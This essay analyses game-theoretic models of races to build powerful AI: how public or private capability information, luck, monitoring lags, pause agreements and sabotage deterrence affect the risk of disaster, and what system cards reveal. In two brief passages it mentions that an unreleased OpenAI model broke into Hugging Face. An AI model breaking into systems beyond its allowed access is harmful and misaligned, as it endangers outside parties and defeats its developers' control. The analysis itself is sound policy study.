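With public information, the leader's safety equals the gap, up to a maximum of 1. Without that maximum, the average gap of 2/3 would give a risk of 33% again. Because a gap larger than 1 adds no further safety, the leader's average safety is 58%, and the risk is 42%.

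These averages hide large differences between individual races.

| Capabilities | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 40% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0 |

With private information, the leader can't tell these two races apart, so it sets its safety at 0.6 in both. With public information, it sees that its rival is close in the first race and cuts its safety to 0.2. In the second, it sees that nobody can catch it and takes every precaution. At this level of enmity, disclosure raises the risk in the half of possible races where the laggard has more than half the leader's capability, and lowers it in the other half.

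Whether a race is close depends on how much time a team saves by skipping precautions. Suppose complete safety takes six months, so that one point of capability is worth six months. A leader with an enmity of 1 and a two-month lead would then take a third of the precautions. With an enmity of 0.5, it would take two thirds. Claude Mythos Preview's lead of a month or two over public models would therefore be dangerously small if full precautions took six months, but comfortable if they took three weeks.

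### When public information is safer

Armstrong and colleagues call their result "the curse of too much information", but they also point out an exception. If enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private. With two teams, the formulas give these risks:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
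| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 10% |

Lower enmity helps more when capabilities are public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety a leader can maintain for a given gap, since that safety is Δ/e. With private information, the same change raises a team's safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. In the second row the gap also never exceeds 0.5, so the leader never has a larger lead than full safety requires. When e is 0.5, private information becomes the safer case once μ is above about 1.67.

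The last row shows the opposite extreme. With private information, a team takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. With public information, a strong leader also takes risks whenever its rival is close, which is much more common than both teams being weak. Both risks shrink as μ grows, but the risk under private information shrinks faster.

Adding teams mostly raises the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the risks at the three levels of information are 60%, 67% and 67%, so the amount of information hardly matters any more. With a μ of 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk under public information from 10% to 22%, but lowers the risk under private information from about 1% to 0.5% because it is less likely that all five are weak. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn use a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential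 Risk* and also find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information where enmity and μ are low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, which helps lower enmity.

Information can also help teams agree to make the race less fierce. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge that the winner will give a share of its profits to good causes. Because the winner keeps less, losing matters less, which works like a cut in enmity. In the race between capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, the leader's safety is 0.2 without a pledge. If both teams think that giving the profits away is half as bad as a disaster, and both pledge 89% of the profits, the leader can be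 completely safe and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.56, and the laggard's from 0 to about 0.44.

Bova and colleagues find that teams are often more willing to make such a pledge once they know everyone's capabilities, although they can be less willing when enmity is high. They also note that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

### Simplifications that matter

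The model treats capability as one number that everyone can know exactly. In practice, a developer may lead in coding and trail in biology, and rivals have only rough estimates of its capability. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270. A leader that has only a vague idea of its lead can't calculate how much safety it can add and still win, so even a well-documented race falls between the model's private-information and public-information cases.

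The model also assumes that all safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. In practice, some safety work makes an AI model more useful, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A developer gives up nothing by doing this kind of work, so a close rival is no reason to skip it.

The teams also choose only once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that the model therefore can't address whether rivals could watch each other and slow down together. Armstrong and colleagues knew their model was simple, and they mention uncertain information, enmities that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time as possible refinements.

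### The jump at the finish line

The most important assumption may be that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post written with help from Nuño Sempere, calls the effect of this rule a "cliff".

Suppose two teams have equal capabilities, both know it, and their enmity is 1. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.99, it wins for certain, and its expected payoff rises to 0.99 despite the 1% risk of disaster. Its rival then has the same reason to go down to 0.98, and each has reason to keep undercutting the other until both reach zero safety.

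When each team knows only its own capability, a small cut in safety changes its chance of winning only slightly. With μ at 2, a team with a capability of 1 that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, which isn't worth the added danger. On this view, information is harmful in the model mainly because it shows a team exactly where a small safety cut would decide the race.

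The post replaces the cliff with a chance of winning that changes gradually. A team should then move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins).

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. Moving some staff would raise its chance of winning to 55% and lower its chance of safety to 76%. That is a rise of a tenth and a fall of a twentieth, so the left side is 0.5. If its rival is equally careful, the right side is the enmity. The company should therefore move the staff if its enmity is 1, but not if it is 0.4. Without the cliff, the company still has an incentive to cut corners, but the incentive now depends on how much speed it gains for the safety it gives up.

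Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had been puzzled by the finding that information makes a race less safe. In a comment on the post, he called the cliff a more satisfying explanation than the one Armstrong and colleagues give. He thinks such cliffs mostly don't exist in reality, because nobody can be sure who will win and a company that comes second can probably still capture a lot of value. He concludes that teams knowing a little more about each other is unlikely to be a problem.

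Shah's second reason doesn't require any change to the model, which already represents a valuable second place as low enmity. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a μ of 2, the risk is 12% with private information and 10% with public information. His first reason does require a change, and how much it helps depends on how much luck affects who wins.

People disagree about whether the developer that comes second in a race to powerful AI would gain anything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of being beaten will dominate both sides' decisions in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), however large the possible disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) responds to advocates of racing that it isn't obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The market for current products favours Shah's view,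 because companies a few months behind still find customers. But Armstrong and colleagues assume a single system powerful enough to transform the world, and today's market is weak evidence of how much a company would lose by being second to build one.

Shah says he trusts such models only for broad conclusions that fit his intuition in hindsight. By that standard, the model could not have persuaded him that information is dangerous, so his comment is better evidence about the cliff than about disclosure in general.

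### Developers who test their own models

The no-information case is the safest in every example above, so the model could be read as an argument for ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to this case, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work, and so were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities.

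Developers now test their own models constantly, and their system cards show how much they learn. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the no-information case as a lower limit on what the parties to a race know, and consider the private-information case closer to real programmes, which often keep their results secret. Developers are still partly ignorant of x, because a test score describes a developer's current model, whereas x stands for how well placed the team is to build a transformative system first. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, changed its mind several times about what might slow the company down.

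If developers stopped publishing, they would still know their own results, so the race would move from the public case to the private one. In the first example, this would lower the risk from 42% to 33%. Most of the danger in that example, the rise from 0 to 33%, comes from teams learning about themselves, and they could undo it only by no longer testing their own models.

A real developer needs safety tests to find out how well its precautions work, so going without them would be reckless. The teams in the model don't need tests because they choose a safety level directly and know exactly how much protection it gives them.

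Withholding information can also raise the risk. In the race with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, a regulator that banned system cards to calm the competition would raise the risk of disaster from 67% to 78%.

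## When knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, much of the danger of public information comes from the rule that the best score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but limit the race to two states and let luck affect who wins. They conclude that the race is safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Their account of how luck changes a race holds up well, but their comparison of public and private information is less reliable.

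### A race with luck in it

As before, each party has a capability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, which leaves it with a performance k = x − s. If its rival's performance is k′, its chance of winning is

exp(mk) / (exp(mk) + exp(mk′)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 each side has an even chance of winning, and as m grows the better performer wins more reliably. A lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at m = 5 and 99% of the time at m = 50.

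Suppose two parties have equal capabilities and both know it. Under the old rule, each undercuts the other's safety until neither takes any precautions. When luck also affects who wins, a small cut in safety, ε, raises a party's chance of winning by only mε/4. Winning instead of losing raises its payoff by es, where e is enmity and s is the level of safety. The extra danger lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it matters only in the half of races that the party wins. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me). With an enmity of 0.9, equal rivals keep 4% of full safety at m = 50 and 44% at m = 5, and they take every precaution below about m = 2.2.

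In a forum post about the paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use this result to explain why leading AI laboratories regularly publish what their models can do and still invest in safety, which the older model would not predict. They argue that if progress is even moderately uncertain, a small edge isn't worth the risk of an accident.

At m = 5, a party that drops every precaution wins 99% of the time against an equal rival that keeps them all, so the race is still decisive by everyday standards. At m = 2, the same party wins 88% of the time.

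Luck also has a downside when the parties are far apart. The table gives the risk of disaster under public information, with an enmity of 1, for the two races in the previous section.

| Capabilities | Best score always wins | m = 5 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 80% | 58% | 32% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 0 | 17% | 12% |

The close race becomes much safer, but the distant one becomes more dangerous because the laggard now has some chance of winning. At m = 5, it takes only a quarter of the possible precautions and wins about a fifth of the time.

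### Public against private information

Public information about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. Parties that learn they are far apart compete less, while parties that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the second effect fades faster as luck matters more to the outcome. A small safety cut changes the odds of winning most when two rivals are level, so that is also where a larger role for luck most reduces the benefit of cutting. Close rivals who know each other's capabilities therefore restore their precautions quickly as luck matters more.

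With private information, neither party knows whether the race is close. A weak party never learns that it is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. The winner is also usually some distance ahead of the loser, so a small fall in m barely changes either party's chances, and safety recovers slowly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, and find that public information is safer below about m = 6 and riskier above it. They also prove that having no information is never riskier than having private information. A party that knows nothing about its own capability is as likely to be ahead as behind, so it has little reason to take risks.

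The formulas from Armstrong and colleagues can be used to check the simulation when m is very high. At these values they give a risk of about 49.5% with either public or private information, and 20% with no information. So the extra danger of publicity in the simulation disappears again in a perfectly decisive race. This is a coincidence, because with an enmity of 0.9 the risks with public and private information cross at almost exactly μ = 1.44. For a larger μ, public information stays riskier.

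A general condition for the perfectly decisive race follows from the same formulas. When μ is at least 1 + e, the risk is (3eμ − e²)/(3μ²) with public information and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) with private information. Public information is therefore riskier when

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²) / (3e).

Emery-Xu and colleagues print this inequality with a cube on the first bracket, apparently by mistake. At an enmity of 0.2, making capabilities public is riskier only if μ is above about 2.5. Above an enmity of about 0.62, it is riskier for every μ that the condition covers. The strongest case for disclosure in either model is therefore among rivals who don't much mind losing to each other, in races where skill counts for little.

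### A problem with the crossover

The crossover at m = 6 is less secure, because the paper's formula for private information fails a simple test. When μ is close to zero, all parties have almost the same capability, so there is nothing to find out and the three information cases should give the same safety level. At an enmity of 1, the no-information formula and the public-information equations both give 2/m, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/m.

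The formula appears to treat the chance of winning as though it depended on the parties' capabilities, when it depends on their performances after each has chosen its safety. This exaggerates what a party with private information can gain by cutting corners, and so exaggerates the risk. Solving the private case numerically from the definition of the game gives a different picture (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9, figures good to about a point):

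| Decisiveness | No information | Private, paper's formula | Private, solved directly | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 0 | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| m = 5 | 1% | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| Very high | 20% | 49.5% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Under the paper's formula, public information is slightly safer at m = 5 and much safer at m = 3, as in the published simulation. The direct solution makes private information safer at both points, so the crossover seems to come from the formula rather than the race itself.

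This covers only one pair of values for μ and enmity, and the comparison could differ for other values. It doesn't affect the result for equal rivals, which doesn't use the private-information formula. Luck makes a visibly close race much less dangerous, but it is still an open question whether publicity is then safer than secrecy, and low decisiveness alone is not a good enough reason to expect that. In their forum post, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn readers against updating too strongly on "any specific model (including our own!)".

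### When the loser can cause the disaster

In both models so far, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's, giving the winner's safety a weight of γ and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ. At γ = 1, only the winner's safety matters, as before. At γ = 0.5, the loser's carelessness is as dangerous as the winner's, which might be the case if both test powerful systems before the race ends.

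With no information, each party's safety is its old level multiplied by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e), where e is enmity. In a perfectly decisive race with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the old level is 0.8, where 1 is full safety. At γ = 0.5 the multiplier is 0.55, so safety drops to 0.44 and the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

The main cause is free-riding. Each party bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but now gets only part of the benefit, like a country that cuts its carbon emissions. The loser is also more likely to be the weaker party, which already had more reason to take risks. Some weak parties become more careful because their choices now matter even if they lose, but free-riding has the stronger effect in the paper's results. Risk rises with the loser's share whatever the parties know about each other.

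Enmity makes this worse. In simulations with public information, races can become as dangerous as possible even at low enmity if they are highly decisive or the loser bears a large share of the risk.

The extension suits AI better than the original assumption does. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased and had not won any race. If developers can do serious harm during testing, a distant rival's recklessness matters even if the rival never catches up, so publicity that lets the leader relax is no longer enough for safety. In their forum post, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers in such a race should focus more on high-capability parties, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader so that it has less reason to skimp on safety.

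### Laggards with something to lose

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives a less reassuring view of large gaps. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer version, or wait. Using more of its knowledge makes a state more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Each state always knows how much the other has learned.

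Suppose a laggard expects to lose if it waits. If it gambles now, it has a 30% chance of winning and an 11% chance of causing a disaster. In the remaining 59% of cases, it loses later. Let a victory be worth 0, a disaster −1 and a defeat −e, where e is the laggard's enmity. Waiting then has a payoff of −e, and gambling has an expected payoff of −0.11 − 0.59e, so the laggard gambles if e is above about 0.27. If it had caught up first, it could have had the same chance of success with much less danger, because it would have understood the technology better.

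A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to gain much by taking risks, the laggard holds back and a gap is safer than a tie. When enmity is very low, there may be no risk in either case, because both states wait until they have mastered the technology.

This differs from the perfectly decisive race, where a large gap brings complete safety, because a laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model can still win. The race between capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2 showed a milder form of the same effect once luck gave the weaker party a chance. Since both states in the model always know each other's position, it can't compare openness with secrecy. But it does show that learning of a large gap calms the laggard only if the laggard can accept losing or sees no way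 to win.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version of the technology if each use has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits until it has caught up. Above 20%, the leader waits as well, and the two use only the safer version if they draw level. A published method that cut the chance of disaster per use from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would start using the powerful version they had been avoiding. If the technology is already safe enough for both to use freely, further safety improvements reduce the risk.

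### Is the AI race decisive?

Nobody can measure m directly. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the same paper written with AI in mind, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) suggest how to judge whether it is high or low. If researchers can reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known algorithms, today's gap between leader and laggard should strongly affect who wins, so m should be high. If nobody knows which algorithm will work, a party that is behind may find it first, and m is lower.

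Recent AI products suggest that leads depend on luck, or at least don't last. Anthropic's lead with Claude Mythos Preview was only a month or two, and in September its Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark 19 days after OpenAI released Astra. Open-weight models are also close enough behind that a good idea could change the order.

But a benchmark lead can change hands many times without deciding the race. In these models, the winner is the first developer to build a system powerful enough to settle the competition, so only the last change of leader determines the outcome. Frequent changes may show only that the companies are close, which is dangerous if the final stretch turns out to be decisive.

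The main argument that a race would be decisive is that AI is beginning to do AI research, which could turn a small lead into a large one before others catch up. METR's estimate that AI use caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration gives this some support.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals. If competitors have also roughly doubled their pace, nobody locks in a lead. A rival two months behind at the old pace could then cover that distance in about one month, and might find the race closer than before. The lock-in argument holds only if a lead gives a developer better research tools faster than its rivals can copy or buy comparable ones, which a study of one company couldn't show.

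The time that safety precautions take also matters, because the model measures a lead relative to it. Suppose full precautions take six months and m is 5. A lead of 0.1 is then about 18 days, and it wins 62% of the time. If better methods cut the precautions to three weeks, the same 18 days becomes a lead of about 0.86. That lead would win 62% of the time only if m were about 0.6, a level at which equal rivals take every precaution. Speeding up safety work may therefore do more to make a race safer than any decision about what to publish.

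Beliefs about decisiveness may matter as much as the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to think a race more decisive when they expect rapid progress, and they warn that unfounded hype about fast, certain progress can add risk. If two equal rivals with an enmity of 0.9 both come to believe that m is 10 instead of 3, their safety falls from 74% to 22% of the maximum, although neither has learned anything new about the other's capability. A safety publication reporting that AI now leads a quarter of a company's research could have this effect on readers, whatever it shows about the capability gap between rivals.

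### Who learns what

Emery-Xu and colleagues list several things their model leaves out. It fixes what each party knows, whereas real states choose whether to reveal a capability, hide it or spy on a rival. It treats decisiveness, m, as constant and known to everyone, though m may rise as a technology matures, and a party may cut corners because it thinks its rival believes m is high, even if it doesn't believe so itself. The model also leaves out agreements, in which information lets each side make its restraint depend on the other's. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies one such agreement, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. It finds that when the rewards for leading are high, whether the two can avoid a race depends on the size of the gap between them.

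For safety publications, the most important omission in these models is one-sided disclosure. In the models, public information reveals both parties' capabilities at once, but a system card reveals only its publisher's capability, and the publisher learns nothing about the reader's.

In the perfectly decisive version with an enmity of 1, a race between capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0 shows how one-sided disclosure can raise the risk. With private information, the stronger party sets its safety at 0.6, scores 0.6 and wins, and the risk is 40%. If it publishes its capability without changing its plans, the weaker party can work out the score it has to beat, lower its own safety to just under 0.4 and win, which raises the risk to about 60%. A leader that expected this would cut its own precautions to stay ahead. The risk is 80% when both capabilities are public, so one-sided disclosure alone causes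 about half of the increase from 40%.

If the rival's capability is 0.2, the risk stays at 40%. The rival can't win even with no precautions, but the leader doesn't know that, so it still sets its safety at 0.6. If both capabilities were public, the leader would see how far ahead it was and take every precaution. A large gap reduces the risk only if the leader learns the rival's capability, and the leader's own publications can't provide that information.

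On this reasoning, disclosure is most likely to make a race safer when it comes from the party that is behind. But that party has the least reason to publish, and weakness is hard to prove. When all developers publish system cards, they come closer to the two-sided case, but only roughly, because they publish at different times and say little about models they use only internally.

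## Races over time: hidden progress and the chance to slow down

Most of the race models so far let each party choose its precautions only once, but real developers watch each other for years. A developer that sees its rival slow down can slow down too, and one that discovers its rival's secret advance can speed up again. The effect of a safety publication on a race therefore depends partly on how its readers can still respond.

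### Why laggards lose heart

Economists have studied races of this kind, mostly for patents, since the 1980s. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987) modelled firms that observe each other's progress and respond to it. In such models, a firm that sees it is far behind tends to reduce its effort, and firms compete hardest when they are level.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, includes an example that helps explain this. Two firms divide a market, and the share of a firm with capability x is e^(γx) divided by the sum of e^(γx) for both firms, where γ measures how strongly the market favours the better product. If γ is 2 and the firms are level, each has half the market, and a firm that improves by 0.1 gains about 5 percentage points. A firm that is two units behind has less than 2% of the market, and the same improvement gains it only about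 0.4 points. The leader would also gain very little from that improvement, because it already has more than 98% of the market.

If AI developers behaved like these firms, evidence of a large gap would ease a race and evidence of a small gap would intensify it, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But an AI race, unlike a patent race, could cause a disaster that ruins both rivals, and that shared danger gives closely matched developers a reason to hold back together.

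### A race against safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. They recall that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

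At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so if time is measured in years, one unit of capability is a year of progress at full speed. A safety threshold also advances, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. It represents the state of alignment research and of the institutions that have to cope with AI.

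The risk is zero while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is some chance of disaster each year, called the hazard, which stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because a model that is already too capable remains dangerous until safety catches up.

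A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. Suppose, with invented figures, that α is 0.3, β is 0.2, and safety advances at half the speed of racing (g = 0.5). If both firms race, each firm's profit grows by about 10% a year. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety, it grows by about 5%. Pacing removes the risk but gives up 5 points of growth a year, so it is worthwhile if racing carries a hazard of at least 5% a year.

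In general, let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and let λ be the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the real, possibly rising, one. For two level firms on the safety threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current yearly profit, and joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

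λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

With r at 0.2 and a hazard of 10%, pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit and racing is worth 5.

### Three levels of risk

Both firms would be better off pacing, but that doesn't mean they will. In the example, a firm that slows from full speed to 0.5 loses 15 points of profit growth. It gets 10 points back if its rival slows as well, because the rival's progress then erodes its profits more slowly, but nothing if the rival keeps racing. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15%, or (1 − g)α in general. Even then, it reduces risk only if the leader does it, because risk depends on the more capable firm.

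| Effective hazard | In the example | What Fudenberg and Koh find |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the two | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Pacing is an equilibrium, and permanent racing is not |

In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race a little further, but then pauses until either safety or its rival reaches it, so it gives up its lead. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety if necessary and then advance with it.

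With r at 0.2 and a constant hazard of 10%, level firms will pause only if they are less than about 1.2 years of full-speed progress above the threshold, which means a wait of up to 2.3 years. If safety is further behind than that, they race even in the pacing equilibrium, because they would lose growth during a long pause and still be exposed to the disaster.

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that is on the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival is willing to pace, the leader can slow down, let the rival draw level, and stay safe from then on. If the rival is set on racing, slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing at once. Even if a system card gave the rival's exact capability, the leader would still need to know what the rival will do next to decide whether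 to slow down.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the two cutoffs fall from 5% to 2% and from 15% to 6%, mainly because racing then adds less growth over pacing. This somewhat supports publishing safety methods that every developer can use, though the model treats g as fixed and leaves out who produces the safety research. Stafford and colleagues' example suggested the opposite, since a safer technology tempted both states to use it more.

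### What a hidden lead is worth

Firms can also keep each other pacing by threatening to race. Each paces as long as both have done so, and both race forever once either stops pacing. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, the threat is credible, and it sustains permanent pacing whenever pacing is worth at least as much as racing. But a firm can carry out the threat only if it sees that the other has stopped pacing.

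Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag. A model now earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay, L. Suppose the lag is four months and safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that secretly races makes four months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices, while the rival, still pacing, makes two. The secret lead is two months' worth, or L(1 − g) in general. When the rival finds out, it also races, but the lead never closes because both firms are then moving at full speed.

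How long a lag pacing can survive depends on the danger. These figures come from solving Fudenberg and Koh's condition for the example, with r at 0.2 and a constant hazard:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | 4 months |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 10% | About 4 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

Secrecy matters most when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile. A lag of a few months makes pacing unsustainable at a hazard of 5.5% but hardly matters at 10%. Shortening the lag doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

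A safety publication about an internal model shortens the lag even if the products on sale stay the same. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, reduced the lag from more than three months to about six weeks. If a rival had been pacing at half speed, the card would have cut the lead Anthropic could build unseen from more than six weeks of progress to about three weeks.

This reading has a weakness, since a firm that means to cheat can just not publish. Fudenberg and Koh argue that firms gain by committing to reveal internal progress, and suggest having a third-party evaluator such as METR work inside the company. A system card is a much weaker version of this commitment, because the developer chooses when to issue it.

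The model also assumes that internal AI systems are harmless until they are deployed. That assumption is hard to accept after OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. If the danger starts as soon as a system is built and the profits come later, secret racing is somewhat less attractive than the table suggests.

Perhaps the more serious omission is that the model has no finish line. Its profits grow indefinitely, so there is always time to punish a developer that cheats. If a few months of secret work could produce a system that settles the competition, the threat to race afterwards would not deter cheating, and the choice would be more like the one-time decision that Armstrong and colleagues studied. People who expect a gradual race have more reason to want disclosure of internal progress than people who expect a sudden end to it.

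### How fast the news has to travel

The danger in the deployment-lag model is that a rival has secretly sped up. *Racing to Ruin*, by the same authors, is about learning that a rival has stopped. In its model, each of two firms advances at full speed until it decides to stop for good. Only development creates danger, so the danger ends once both have stopped.

When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop advancing the technology at a certain point. Continuing a little longer raises a firm's later profits by some proportion but adds some chance of disaster. Beyond that point, the risk outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

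When news of a stop is delayed, the firm that stops first loses ground to a rival that hasn't heard yet, and it still faces the danger the rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which racing brings disaster after one year on average, taking the unit of time as a year. If news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, racing forever is an equilibrium. If it arrives faster, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The limit is this long because the hazard is so high. With the earlier figures for profits and discounting and a hazard of 0.35 a year, it falls to about four years.

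Even with faster news, firms continue past the safe stopping point for a while because each would rather stop second. Under fairly mild conditions, though, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the time news takes to travel. When news is fast, outlasting a rival brings only a brief advantage, while every extra month of joint racing does both firms a lot of harm.

All this assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops. In their example, with the same high hazard, take a firm that sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the sort that would stop at all:

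- If news takes more than about 2.3 years on average, both firms stopping on the same day is an equilibrium, because waiting to check on the rival is too dangerous. Racing forever is an equilibrium as well.
- If news takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, checking becomes cheap enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Neither stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
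- If news takes less than about 7 months, stopping first pays, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

So a modest improvement in monitoring can make things worse before a larger one makes them better. In this example, if trust is below about 5%, stopping first isn't worthwhile no matter how fast monitoring is.

Safety publications are a poor way to learn whether a developer has paused development. A new system card proves that work has continued, but a lack of publications is only weak evidence of a pause. A rival that wants to confirm one needs someone inside the developer with access to its computing records and unreleased models.

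### Why a pause gets harder to hold

A pause may not last even with inspectors. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies two countries that agree to stop advancing AI while safety research continues. Each worries that the other will secretly resume, and will honour the agreement only if it would have time to respond.

In Gan's example the follower is six months behind. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This source shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, and by month 24 the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and at month 18.9 the burden of monitoring begins to outweigh the agreement's benefit to one of the countries.

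Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan takes several inputs from a published scenario and presents the results as illustrations, so the exact months mean little, but the direction of the effect is more believable. If evaluators and published reports that both sides trust can replace some of the inspectors' work, an agreement should last longer. However, Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the risk that inspections expose secrets a country needs for its security.

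### Sabotage instead of pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's papers, a firm that falls behind can race or slow down. A state can also damage its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence based on this option. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

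The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state that builds superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of the AI and endanger everyone if it doesn't. Its rivals would therefore probably threaten the project with something like a cyberattack, and the threat alone might stop it.

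Sabotage would punish cheating more severely than a race would. In the deployment-lag model, a party that cheats keeps its secret lead for good because its rival can only match its speed, but an attack on its data centres could take that lead away. In principle, the threat of sabotage could therefore sustain a pacing agreement that the threat of racing could not.

The main objection is that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), intelligence services can track chips, computing power and data centres, but these may be poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which it developed with much less infrastructure than American developers used. Progress may also come in bursts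 too quick to detect and respond to, and it is spread over many laboratories and sites. Spying is also a problem, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal it too.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. Suppose that 5 in 100 large foreign projects threaten to give their owner a decisive advantage, and that intelligence services raise the alarm over 90% of these and 10% of the harmless ones. That gives 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of alarms are real. Suppose also that a state strikes whenever it sees more than a 20% chance of a real threat, the level at which the laggard attacked in Patell and Guest's example. It would act on every alarm, and about two thirds of its strikes would hit harmless projects.

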